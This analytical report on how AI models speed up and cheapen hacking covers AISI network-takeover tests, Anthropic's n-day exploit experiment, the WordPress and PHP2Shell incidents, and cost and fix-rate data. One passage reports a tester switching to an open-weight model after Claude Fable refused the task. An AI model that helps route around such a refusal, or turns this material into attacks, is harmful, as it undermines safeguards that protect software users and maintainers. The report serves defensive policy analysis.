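| Network | Model | Complete takeovers | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 steps |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps |
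| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | |

Ten runs are too few to rank models that succeed two, three and six times. With three successes in ten, the true rate could be between about 7% and 65%. The average number of steps completed is a better guide to small differences. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 come close to completing The Last Ones by that measure.

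A run on this network can be very cheap. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost at roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. But GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. As with the two crude Firefox exploits, a low price per attempt means little if the attempts do not finish. DeepSeek V4 Pro did save money on shorter exercises that both it and Opus 4.5 always completed, costing 28 cents per exercise compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

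The Last Ones was built with a sequence of weaknesses for an attacker to find. Completing it shows that a model can carry out a long sequence of known steps, which is what we would expect if AI mainly makes known kinds of attack cheaper.

Zero Energy is a more demanding test because nobody planned a route through it. AISI spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps, following many recommended defensive practices, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's head had expected the network to hold out for much longer than it did. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

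GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so there are no failed runs to add to the $168. That figure is therefore much closer to a true cost per success than the $2,000 for a Firefox exploit. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues assumed for a professional penetration tester, $168 pays for less than three hours of work. It seems very unlikely that a person could take over Zero Energy in that time, but confirming this would require a human attempt on the same network.

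The models also did things in Zero Energy that AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. They made guesses about the system, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools when the existing ones did not work. Good human attackers do this too, and experts usually regard working out what to try when the standard tools fail as their skill, so it is hard to describe this as only taking over the tedious work. The specialists who spent months securing the network had missed the routes that the models found, which is some evidence that the models can find attacks that experts miss. The evidence would be stronger if a human team had tried to break in first and failed.

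Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out two other weaknesses in AISI's result. A mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching. The mistake may not matter much, because real companies make many mistakes too. The missing security team matters more, because even the fastest run lasted more than five hours, and the median run more than 15. That would have given defenders a long time to notice an intruder experimenting with their systems.

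## How quickly can AI turn a published fix into a working exploit?

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the program before and after to work out which flaw the fix removes. Specialists did this by hand for years before AI agents existed, so these publicly known flaws, called n-days, are the cleanest test of the view that AI mainly makes known kinds of attack cheaper. Somebody has already found the flaw, so AI can only make exploiting it faster, cheaper and possible for more people.

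Speed matters a lot after a fix is published because attackers try to build an exploit before users install the update. If they used to finish too late, doing the same work faster could be enough for them to succeed.

### Anthropic's experiment

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn published fixes into working exploits, using 18 fixed flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the Windows kernel. The flaws became public after the models' knowledge cutoffs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), so the models could not have memorised published exploits.

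For Firefox, each model received the fix's code changes, the severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's programmers had written for it. Windows was harder because its source code is secret, so the models worked from the compiled program files, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's public notice about each flaw.

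| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed flaws in the test | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to the first of these | about 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to the last of these | about 3 hours | within 6 hours |
| Full exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Full exploits by the next-best model | 2 | none |

In each of the 18 Windows results, a program running from an ordinary user account crashed the whole machine through the flaw that the fix had removed. This shows that the model had located the flaw and could trigger it, but an attacker who can already run programs on a computer gains little by crashing it. The 18 crashes cost about $2,200 in total, or $122 each. Mythos Preview gained full control of the machine in only eight cases, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per exploit.

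Even those eight exploits would not let an outsider in, because all 21 flaws are useful only to someone who already has some access to the machine. As in the earlier Firefox tests, the browser exploits did not include a way out of the sandbox.

The times are also best cases, because the researchers made three attempts at each step and counted the fastest successful one. This is a fair measure of elapsed time for an attacker who can afford to run several attempts at once, but any one attempt would often be slower or fail. When the researchers made 50 attempts at triggering each of the 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on only seven. The Windows times also leave out about two hours of preparing files for the models.

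### How long would a person need?

Xiao and colleagues cite past cases rather than timing human experts on the same flaws. The WannaCry outbreak came 59 days after Microsoft's fix in 2017, a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023, and 16 of 25 n-days in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant took a month or more to exploit.

These figures do not measure how long it takes to write an exploit. WannaCry's makers did not have to build one from the fix. They used an exploit, widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, that was leaked a month after the fix came out. Attackers may also wait for a good target, or see no reason to hurry.

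BUSBY's median of 22 days per exploit is a better baseline. Mythos Preview took between one and about 12 hours for each Firefox exploit, which is roughly 40 to 500 times as fast. At the RAND study's wage rates, 22 days of work cost about $12,600, around six times as much as one of the Windows exploits. The comparison is rough because BUSBY attacked many kinds of product and needed its exploits to be reliable, and Anthropic's figure leaves out the staff who built the test. But it suggests that AI reduces time by a much larger factor than cost, which would be surprising if its main effect were to lower cost.

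The Windows results also show that people can misjudge which flaws are worth worrying about. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. A crash does not contradict Microsoft's rating, but the model also gained full control through one flaw in Microsoft's lowest category, "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft assumes human attackers when it rates flaws, which seems right. If a rating partly reflects how tedious a flaw would be for a person to exploit, it will be too low for an AI agent.

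The results do not fully support the researchers' conclusion that one person could now turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise". Mythos Preview failed to gain control through 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. Specialists prepared the test machines and the checks that showed which exploits worked, and nobody without training took part. However, the tools were simple, and a moderately skilled person could probably assemble something similar.

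Access to the model was a bigger obstacle in June. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, wrote two Firefox exploits and none for Windows with its safeguards off. Access has probably become less of an obstacle since. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to ten months on hacking tasks through most of 2025. That gap has narrowed, and in August GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on browser flaws.

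### WordPress in July 2026

On 17 July 2026, WordPress released fixes for two flaws that together let anyone on the internet take over a standard WordPress site without a password. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls this the first critical flaw of its kind in the core of WordPress in nearly a decade. The security company Searchlight Cyber had found the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell*.

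Searchlight Cyber at first withheld the technical details, a common way of giving users time to update. But the security company Tenable reports that several exploits appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. Searchlight Cyber published its own account three days after the fix because exploits were already circulating. Kues, one of its researchers, wrote that nobody could have found and completed the chain in ten hours without AI.

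Kues was giving an opinion, and nobody timed a human team. It is unclear how many of the exploits on GitHub worked. Some attackers had working exploits, because Wiz found them using the flaws to install lasting backdoors on servers. The timing fits Anthropic's experiment well.

Laboratory speed probably carries over to real attacks better for WordPress than for Windows. An attacker can reach public websites directly and try thousands of them with almost no effort, so even an unreliable exploit is useful. To use one of the Windows exploits, the attacker would first have to get into each machine by other means. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take time that their experiment did not measure. This may partly explain why, according to Lbath and colleagues, the time from disclosure to attack has not changed noticeably in public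 records.

### When a rumour is enough

WordPress published its fix and its update together, but many open-source projects discuss a fix in public before they release it. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, described one such case. Attempts to exploit the flaw began reaching Madhavapeddy's website about ten minutes after the fix became visible. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that such discussions normally take a few days, and that a release within a week or two is reasonable.

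The flaw seems to have been in Cohttp, an OCaml library for web programs. The release notice, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, lists Madhavapeddy among the people who fixed it. OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026) dates the private report to 11 August, the public fix to 14 August and the release to 20 August. If this is the right flaw, attackers could study the fix for six days before users had a release to install.

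The ten-minute figure is not very strong evidence about AI. Attackers have long used requests of this type, and automated scanners send them to websites constantly, so the timing may be partly a coincidence. A simple program that watches for new fixes could also have sent them without a language model.

In Madhavapeddy's own, more informative test, agents found the flaw when given only a rough idea of what it was about. Madhavapeddy "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available", according to the account quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026). Claude Fable refused the task, but this did not prevent the test because Madhavapeddy switched to the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

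A rumour helps because most of the money spent on a search goes on code with no flaw. In an invented example, a project has 500 files and an agent can examine each one for $2. Searching them all costs $1,000. If a rumour narrows the search to five files, the cost falls to $10, and the attacker also knows there is something to find.

This was one fairly simple flaw, and the results were not compared with those of agents given a false rumour. An agent told of a flaw may report one whether or not it exists. But attackers can check a reported flaw by trying to exploit it, so false reports would slow them down but not stop them.

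Maintainers often rely on an embargo, an agreement among the people who know about a flaw to say nothing until the fix is ready. In the past, an embargo could still work if outsiders learned that a flaw existed but not how it worked. Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that maintainers can no longer count on this, at least for simple flaws in open-source code. A careless message about which part of a program needs urgent work could be enough for outsiders to find the flaw.

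### PHP in October 2026

Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled across the finish line*, reports that in August the security company Calif found serious flaws in PHP, which runs about 70% of websites. Calif found them through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted models, and OpenAI and the security company Wiz later confirmed them. The companies involved tried to keep the flaws quiet until a fix was ready, because they knew how quickly AI could produce exploits.

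| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2024 | A small group of PHP maintainers learns of the bug |
| August 2026 | Calif finds the flaws with OpenAI's help |
| 17 October | The first attempts to exploit them appear |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix, and mass attempts begin shortly afterwards |
| By 28 October | Attackers have broken into 24 firewalls |

Attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws began four days before the fix, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that more than one security company saw these attempts. Many websites went offline as a precaution before the fix was released. The attacks on firewalls hit targets in four countries and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked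 network* (Corvin, 2026).

It is not clear how the first attackers learned of the flaws. They may have found the flaws independently, perhaps with the same models. Someone may also have leaked them, since Wiz thanks about ten companies by name for helping to prepare defences, and each company had to know something about the flaws to help.

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, AI found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates support this, but they would not show whether a team had been quietly using the flaws for years.

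Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers already knew of part of the problem, although Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026), writing for Wiz in *PHP2Shell*, say the flaws had remained hidden for more than a decade. AI seems to have contributed mainly the exploit. By Wiz's account, building it meant combining several flaws and adapting the result to each target by repeated testing, and AI models reduced this work to hours. Tzadik and colleagues consider this work "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve".

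If they are right, the PHP case resembles the V8 exploit that experts had dismissed as too much work, and it also fits the view that AI saves labour. But by saving that labour, AI turned a known bug that people had apparently not treated as an emergency into a way of taking over servers across much of the web.

### How long can a flaw stay secret?

PHP's fix came between seven and 12 weeks after Calif discovered the flaw, within the customary 90 days. That period made sense when outsiders found fewer than 1% of the flaws a team had found in any 90 days, as BUSBY's records suggest they did.

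Nobody has a reliable rediscovery rate for 2026, but it is possible to see how much a higher one would matter. Suppose the chance of somebody else finding a flaw has risen to 50% a year and stays constant over time. The chance over *d* days is then

1 − 0.5^(d/365).

This gives about 16% for 90 days, 5.5% for 30 days and 0.9% for five days. At that invented rate, a secret could be kept for no more than about five days and still be as safe as a 90-day secret used to be.

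Five days would have been far too short for PHP. The companies used the time to prepare rules that block the attack before it reaches a server, and to develop a fix that removed every variant of the flaw. If PHP had published a quick fix in August, attackers could have started building an exploit from it while most of the web was unprepared. Rushed fixes are also more likely to be incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. A very short secrecy period is better suited to a simple flaw in a small library, such as the one in Cohttp.

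For small projects, Madhavapeddy suggests developing fixes in private and releasing updates continuously, according to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog. Private development would have closed the six-day gap in the Cohttp case. The gap was longer for Firefox, where the fixes in Anthropic's experiment were visible in the public code for a median of 19 days before release. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly small updates.

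### Who loses most from faster exploits?

Once a fix is out, users are exposed from the moment an exploit exists until they install the update. The table compares BUSBY's median of 22 days with 12 hours, about the longest Mythos Preview took to produce a successful Firefox exploit. The comparison assumes that attacks begin as soon as the exploit is ready.

| When the user installs the fix | Days exposed if the exploit takes 22 days | Days exposed if it takes 12 hours |
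|---|---|---|
| Day 11 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Day 30 | 8 | 29.5 |
| Day 180 | 158 | 179.5 |

Microsoft's managed update service for companies, which Xiao and colleagues consider fairly quick, forces computers to restart on day 11. A company on this schedule used to be safe from most newly built exploits, but now it could be exposed for a week and a half. A company that takes six months to update was already exposed for most of that time, so faster exploits add only about 14% to its exposure. Slow updaters are still in the most danger, but companies that update promptly lose more of their protection when AI speeds up exploits.

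The length of exposure now depends far more on how long it takes to install the fix than on how long AI takes to write the exploit. Cutting the exploit-writing time from 12 hours to one would add less than half a day of exposure, while installing the fix on day 2 instead of day 11 would remove nine days.

Many users cannot update that quickly. In large organisations, a fix for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to Lbath and colleagues. Hospitals and factories often have to wait for a maintenance window. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when the attacks began. Blocking rules can protect some servers until they are updated, and Wordfence issued its first rules for the WordPress flaws on the day of the fix.

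Administrative delays are growing too. Willison reports that Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, said GitHub used to assign CVE numbers in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks. Craig-Wood therefore releases fixes while the number is still pending. Attackers can study these fixes immediately, but organisations that wait for the number before updating will be weeks behind.

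## What does a vulnerability cost once checking and fixing are counted?

Most published costs of AI-found vulnerabilities cover only the charge for running the model. People also have to check each report and fix the flaw, and much of the time this takes is never billed. If AI mainly makes known work cheaper, counting that time should shrink the saving.

### Five costs

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a search for vulnerabilities into five parts.

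| Symbol | What the money or time pays for |
|---|---|
| G | Generating candidate reports: the model, and the computers that build and run the software under test |
| V | Validating the candidates: reproducing each one, removing duplicates and deciding which are real |
| I | Proving impact: showing what an attacker could do with a real flaw |
| R | Preparing the repair: a patch, tests and an explanation |
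| T | The maintainers' work: setting priorities, reviewing the patch and releasing it |

The total is G + V + I + R + T. For a validated finding, meaning a flaw that a reviewer has confirmed but nobody has repaired yet, the cost is

cost per validated finding = (G + V) / (N × s),

where N is the number of candidate reports and s is the confirmed share. If checking one candidate takes h hours of a person who costs w an hour, then V = N × h × w, and the formula becomes

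cost per validated finding = G / (N × s) + (h × w) / s.

The last term does not depend on the price of the model. Suppose a check takes one hour and costs $150. Checking then adds $167 to the cost of each real flaw if 90% of the candidates are real, and $3,000 if 5% are.

The cost of an accepted fix is (G + V + R + T) / (N × s). The cost of a flaw with proven impact is (G + V + I) / (N × s × e), where e is the share of real flaws that an attacker could exploit. Most of the extra costs fall on defenders, because attackers never pay R or T and can check a flaw by building a working exploit.

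The model charge is easy to calculate from the number of tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A hypothetical run that reads three million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $15 + $5 = $20.

The formulas leave out the cost of building the harness, which can be large, though Pesoli and colleagues ask companies to report it. The formulas also put a price on hours that many open-source maintainers work unpaid.

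### The "$50 bug"

The run in which Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50. But it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed. Someone looking only for that flaw would have had to pay for every run up to the successful one, and possibly for all thousand.

It would be equally wrong to call it a $20,000 bug, because the same money also bought "several dozen" other findings. Pesoli and colleagues take that to mean 24 to 48, which gives

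$20,000 / 48 ≈ $417 and $20,000 / 24 ≈ $833.

Each finding therefore cost at most about $417 to $833 in model charges. The cost per real vulnerability could be much higher, because Anthropic did not say how many findings were duplicates or had no effect on security. If one in five were vulnerabilities, as in the first Firefox campaign, each vulnerability would have cost at most about $2,100 to $4,200, excluding the cost of checking the findings.

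### Checking 112 Firefox reports

In that Firefox campaign, Ben Asher and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 reports, and 22 of them were vulnerabilities. Neither company has published what the search cost or how long the checks took. Pesoli and colleagues assume values for the missing figures to see how much checking might matter.

| | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $5,000 | $20,000 | Assumed |
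| Time to check one report | 30 minutes | 2 hours | Assumed |
| Cost of an expert's hour | $100 | $250 | Assumed |
| Checking all 112 reports | $5,600 | $56,000 | Calculated |
| Model cost per vulnerability | $227 | $909 | Calculated |
| Checking cost per vulnerability | $255 | $2,545 | Calculated |
| Both together, per vulnerability | $482 | $3,455 | Calculated |

On these assumptions, checking costs about as much as the model in the low case and nearly three times as much in the high case. The table somewhat overstates the cost of checking per vulnerability, because it assigns the cost of all the checking to 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed more than 100 of the reported bugs, so most of the other checks also led to a repair. But the table leaves out the cost of making the repairs.

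At the wage in the RAND study, a month of human searching for one flaw costs about $17,000 in labour. That is 19 to 76 times the assumed model cost of a Firefox vulnerability, but only 5 to 36 times the cost with checking included. Including checking shrinks the saving, as the cost view predicts, but the saving remains large. The comparison is rough, because BUSBY needed flaws it could exploit and nobody has shown that most of the 22 Firefox flaws can be exploited. The RAND estimate also leaves out failed searches.

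### When agents do the checking

Pesoli and colleagues published their model in May 2026, and by November agents had taken over much of the work it assigns to people. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the pipeline behind the 948 Linux exploits also confirmed each flaw and generated a patch for it. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the $1.2 million API bill at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability. That price covers G, V, I and a first attempt at R, leaving only T entirely to the maintainers. It is higher than the cost of the OpenBSD findings, but it covers much more of the work. It excludes the salaries of the people who built the pipeline.

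People were already discussing a third of the 948 in public, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If we count only the other two thirds, the cost rises to about $1,900 each.

If a kernel maintainer needs two hours to review each patch, at the same $100 to $250 an hour, reviewing all 948 would cost $190,000 to $474,000. That is well below the model's bill, which is still the largest expense. But the reviews would take 1,896 hours, or 47 working weeks for one person, while the search took 30 hours. The maintainers' time is therefore the bottleneck, and OpenAI cannot simply hire more of them, because few people know the kernel well enough.

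Older cost figures are harder to use. According to the security company Theori, which entered a team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, each team's system had a fixed budget, and the amount it spent did not affect its score. Entrants therefore had little reason to economise, and their spending is a poor guide to the lowest possible cost. Lbath and colleagues cite a June 2026 post by the security company RunSybil whose title gives $600 as the cost of reproducing top results from the contest with generally available models.

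That is very cheap, but reproducing a result is easier than getting it the first time. As Pesoli and colleagues point out, knowing which part of a program contains a flaw, or what kind of flaw to expect, makes the search easier. RunSybil at least knew that the organisers had planted flaws in those projects. The $600 is therefore better evidence that a known task has become cheap than of what a new discovery costs.

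### What the model charge buys

An agent's cost depends on how it uses its tokens. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, examined 200 runs by four agents on ten tasks. In each task, the agent received a real program with a known flaw. It was told where input enters the program but not what the flaw was, and it had two hours to make the program crash.

The agents spent 43.1% of their tokens on navigating and understanding the code, and 17.3% on reasoning about possible flaws and how to trigger them. The largest share of the cost therefore came from reading unfamiliar code, the tedious work that AI has made cheap according to the cost view. In the 67 failed runs, however, Lu and Chen attribute more of the trouble to reasoning about the flaw (40%) than to understanding the code (28%).

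The harness made a surprisingly large difference to the cost.

| Harness | Model | Cost of ten tasks | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $8.58 | 10 | $0.86 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | $21.43 | 8 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $21.06 | 5 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $49.34 | 5 | $9.87 |

With the same model, a solved task cost more than 11 times as much in the Cybench harness as in OpenCode. Lu and Chen suspect that Cybench and EnIGMA discard earlier work too readily and then have to repeat it. Each harness attempted each task only once, so running them again could change the middle of the ranking.

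Lu and Chen added four published cost-saving methods to each harness, but the agent still succeeded at a lower cost in only 39 of 160 comparisons. All four methods made OpenCode 18% to 31% more expensive. Their own method, which keeps a record of what the agent has learned about the code, cut costs by 18% for Codex and 24% for OpenCode on 20 tasks.

Even the worst harness in the table found a crash for less than $10, while the OpenBSD findings cost hundreds of dollars each. The main reason is probably that each of the ten programs was certain to contain a flaw that the agent could reach from the given starting point.

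### How much will cheaper models help?

Lbath and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that, two years after models first reach a given level of performance, the price of that performance is falling by a factor of 4.7 a year. Lower model prices reduce only the part of a vulnerability's cost that depends on the model.

The following invented search produces 100 candidates. A person spends one hour on each, at $150 an hour.

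| Invented example | Model | Checking | Real flaws | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10,000 | $15,000 | 50 | $500 |
| After one year of falling prices | $2,128 | $15,000 | 50 | $343 |
| After two years | $453 | $15,000 | 50 | $309 |
| Today's price, more accurate model | $10,000 | $15,000 | 90 | $278 |
| A tenth of today's price, less accurate model | $1,000 | $15,000 | 20 | $800 |

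The model's price falls by a factor of 22 in two years, but the cost per real flaw falls by only 38%. A more accurate model at today's price saves more. The model with the lowest price can also have the highest total cost. Pesoli and colleagues make this point about open-weight models, which may add more to V than they save on G.

That warning is weaker now than it was in May, because in October 94.5% of the reports from one harness running DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true. If agents also do the checking, as in OpenAI's Linux run, V falls with the price of the model. The $300 minimum in the example applies only if a person has to look at every candidate.

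Preparing a patch already costs very little in model charges. On one benchmark, *VulnResolver* (2026) averaged about 7 cents per reported flaw, or roughly 10 cents per resolved flaw. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that each successful repair cost between 7 cents and $10.11 for flaws in programs that use language models.

A patch that passes the tests may still leave the cause of the flaw in place or break something else, so maintainers have to review it. Some evidence suggests that the better patches need little correction. According to Lbath and colleagues, OpenAI reports that only 0.53% of the fixes from its partners' repair pipeline, the Defense Factory, had to be rolled back. Outsiders have not confirmed that figure, and partners who repair their own software can test a patch more thoroughly than outsiders can.

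Agents are less reliable at deciding what is worth a maintainer's attention. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security model planned and built an elaborate set of tests for zlib, a widely used compression library, without step-by-step instructions, but had more trouble deciding which findings were severe enough to report. In the Glasswing results, the outside security firms also rated many findings less severe than the model had.

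### Better reports, more work

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, has received both bad and good AI-written reports. In July 2025, he complained that most of the reports were invalid, and only about 5% of that year's reports were real. In January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty. By October, according to Lbath and colleagues, he was describing many high-quality reports, mostly about flaws of low or medium severity.

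This lowers the cost per flaw. But a false report needs only a check, whereas a true one also needs a repair, a release and often a public notice. Suppose a maintainer receives 100 reports, and needs one hour to check each and four more to fix each real flaw.

| Invented example | Real flaws | Checking | Fixing | Total | Hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of reports are real | 5 | 100 hours | 20 hours | 120 hours | 24 |
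| 90% of reports are real | 90 | 100 hours | 360 hours | 460 hours | 5.1 |

The time per real flaw falls by almost four fifths, but the maintainer's total workload nearly quadruples. Better AI can therefore make each fix much quicker and still leave a volunteer with more work than they can do. Low severity saves little time, since the maintainer has to examine a flaw to learn that it is minor.

Stenberg's response in October included a post titled *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Treating minor flaws as ordinary bugs would at least save the work of keeping them secret until a release.

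### From a report to a fix

Anthropic's public ledger shows how few candidates have become fixes so far. It covers 680 open-source projects.

| Stage, up to 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
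| Fixed | 629 |

Fewer than 2% of the candidates and about 12% of the reported flaws have a fix. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, but the reviewing firms have already confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic has reported fewer than 1,900 of them. It attributes the backlog to a lack of capacity.

The share of reported flaws with a fix has risen only slowly as the reports have aged. On 22 May, the ledger listed 1,596 reported flaws, of which 97 had a fix. Even if every fix since then had gone to one of those early reports, 967 of them would still have been open more than five months later. Some of the 967 may be duplicates that Anthropic has since removed.

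The count of fixes may be too low or too high. Maintainers may have repaired some flaws without telling Anthropic, and VulnCheck criticised the company for not updating the ledger at all in its first three weeks. The count also includes some flaws that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. In one OpenSSL case, the security company AISLE had found the flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report.

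### Who gets their reports fixed?

Other programmes do much better than Anthropic's, as figures from Lbath and colleagues show.

| Programme | How the reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | Selected | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Selected | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Part of the projects' own testing | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
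| FuzzingBrain | Selected | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws in small, carefully chosen sets of reports, but only 5% to 26% of those that arrived in bulk. In 2019, before AI agents, syzbot was already reporting more kernel bugs than people fixed. Genuine reports can also go unfixed. Companies judged 72% of XBOW's closed reports genuine, but by June 2025 they had fixed only 12% of everything XBOW had sent.

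The programmes differ in too many other ways for the table to prove that finders should send fewer reports. Project Zero chooses important targets and threatens to publish, vendors have had years to fix the bugs it reported, and many of its reports go to big companies with security teams. A volunteer who gets 20 reports in a week may have none of those reasons or resources to act.

The two rows for Anthropic are a closer comparison. Maintainers have fixed 25% of the flaws that an outside firm reviewed, five times the share of those that Anthropic sent directly. Severity probably explains part of this gap, since the firms review the most serious-looking findings first and maintainers also fix those first. The direct reports may also be more recent. But a reviewed report has already been through V, so the maintainer has less to check before starting the repair.

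Review alone does not seem to be enough to get flaws fixed. Security engineers in Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, review the findings first because many maintainers have to sort through more reports in the same limited time (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026). Maintainers have still fixed only 24% of the reported flaws. But they accepted 69% of the patches the programme sent them, according to Lbath and colleagues. The programme may have written patches mainly for the easier flaws, but the gap suggests that maintainers are much more willing to merge a good patch than to write one.

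Software makers who search their own code avoid much of the problem, because they can pay people to do the work and don't have to persuade a stranger that a report is worth reading. Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft have all shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate.

### Why the time to fix has not changed

Public records do not yet show repairs taking longer, even though there are so many more reports. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them on to software makers. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

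The sample is not well suited to detecting an effect of AI, because none of its notices credits an AI system. Makers also have 120 days before the programme publishes, and many probably plan their work around that deadline. The median jumped to 148 days in the latest quarter, which could be the first sign of strain, but that figure is based on only 28 fixes over six weeks.

A median like this also includes only flaws that have been fixed. If a maintainer fixes 100 flaws in about 100 days each and never fixes another 900, the median is still about 100 days. A stable median is therefore compatible with the thousands of open reports in Anthropic's ledger.

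Chrome's developers have become somewhat faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The median time to a fix was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that name an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days, perhaps because they came with better evidence or concerned flaws that were easier to repair. Either way, AI-written reports are not slowing down Chrome's team, which is well funded and wants them.

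For everyone else, the question is who pays for the remaining work. Google paid more than $17 million in bug bounties in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, but a bounty normally rewards the person who finds a flaw, not the one who repairs it. Google and GitHub now require proof with each report in some of their programmes, which moves part of V to the finder, though nobody has measured the effect. Pesoli and colleagues go further and propose that companies that depend on open-source software pay for the search, the checking and the patch before they contact a maintainer. They would judge this work by the number of accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time, a figure that none of the large AI campaigns has published.

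## Have real attacks become faster, cheaper or more frequent?

The attacks on WordPress and PHP in 2026 came roughly as quickly as expected from the laboratory tests. But public records of thousands of other attacks show much less change. Researchers also time attacks in different ways, and their results range from no change since 2022 to a fall from two years to three hours.

### Two to five days, or minus seven

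The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that it has reliable evidence attackers have used. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing by CISA, for flaws listed within 90 days. For records from 2022 to mid-July 2026, the median was two to five days in every year, with no trend. The share of each year's entries that CISA listed on or before the day the record appeared also showed no trend, ranging from 24% to 30%.

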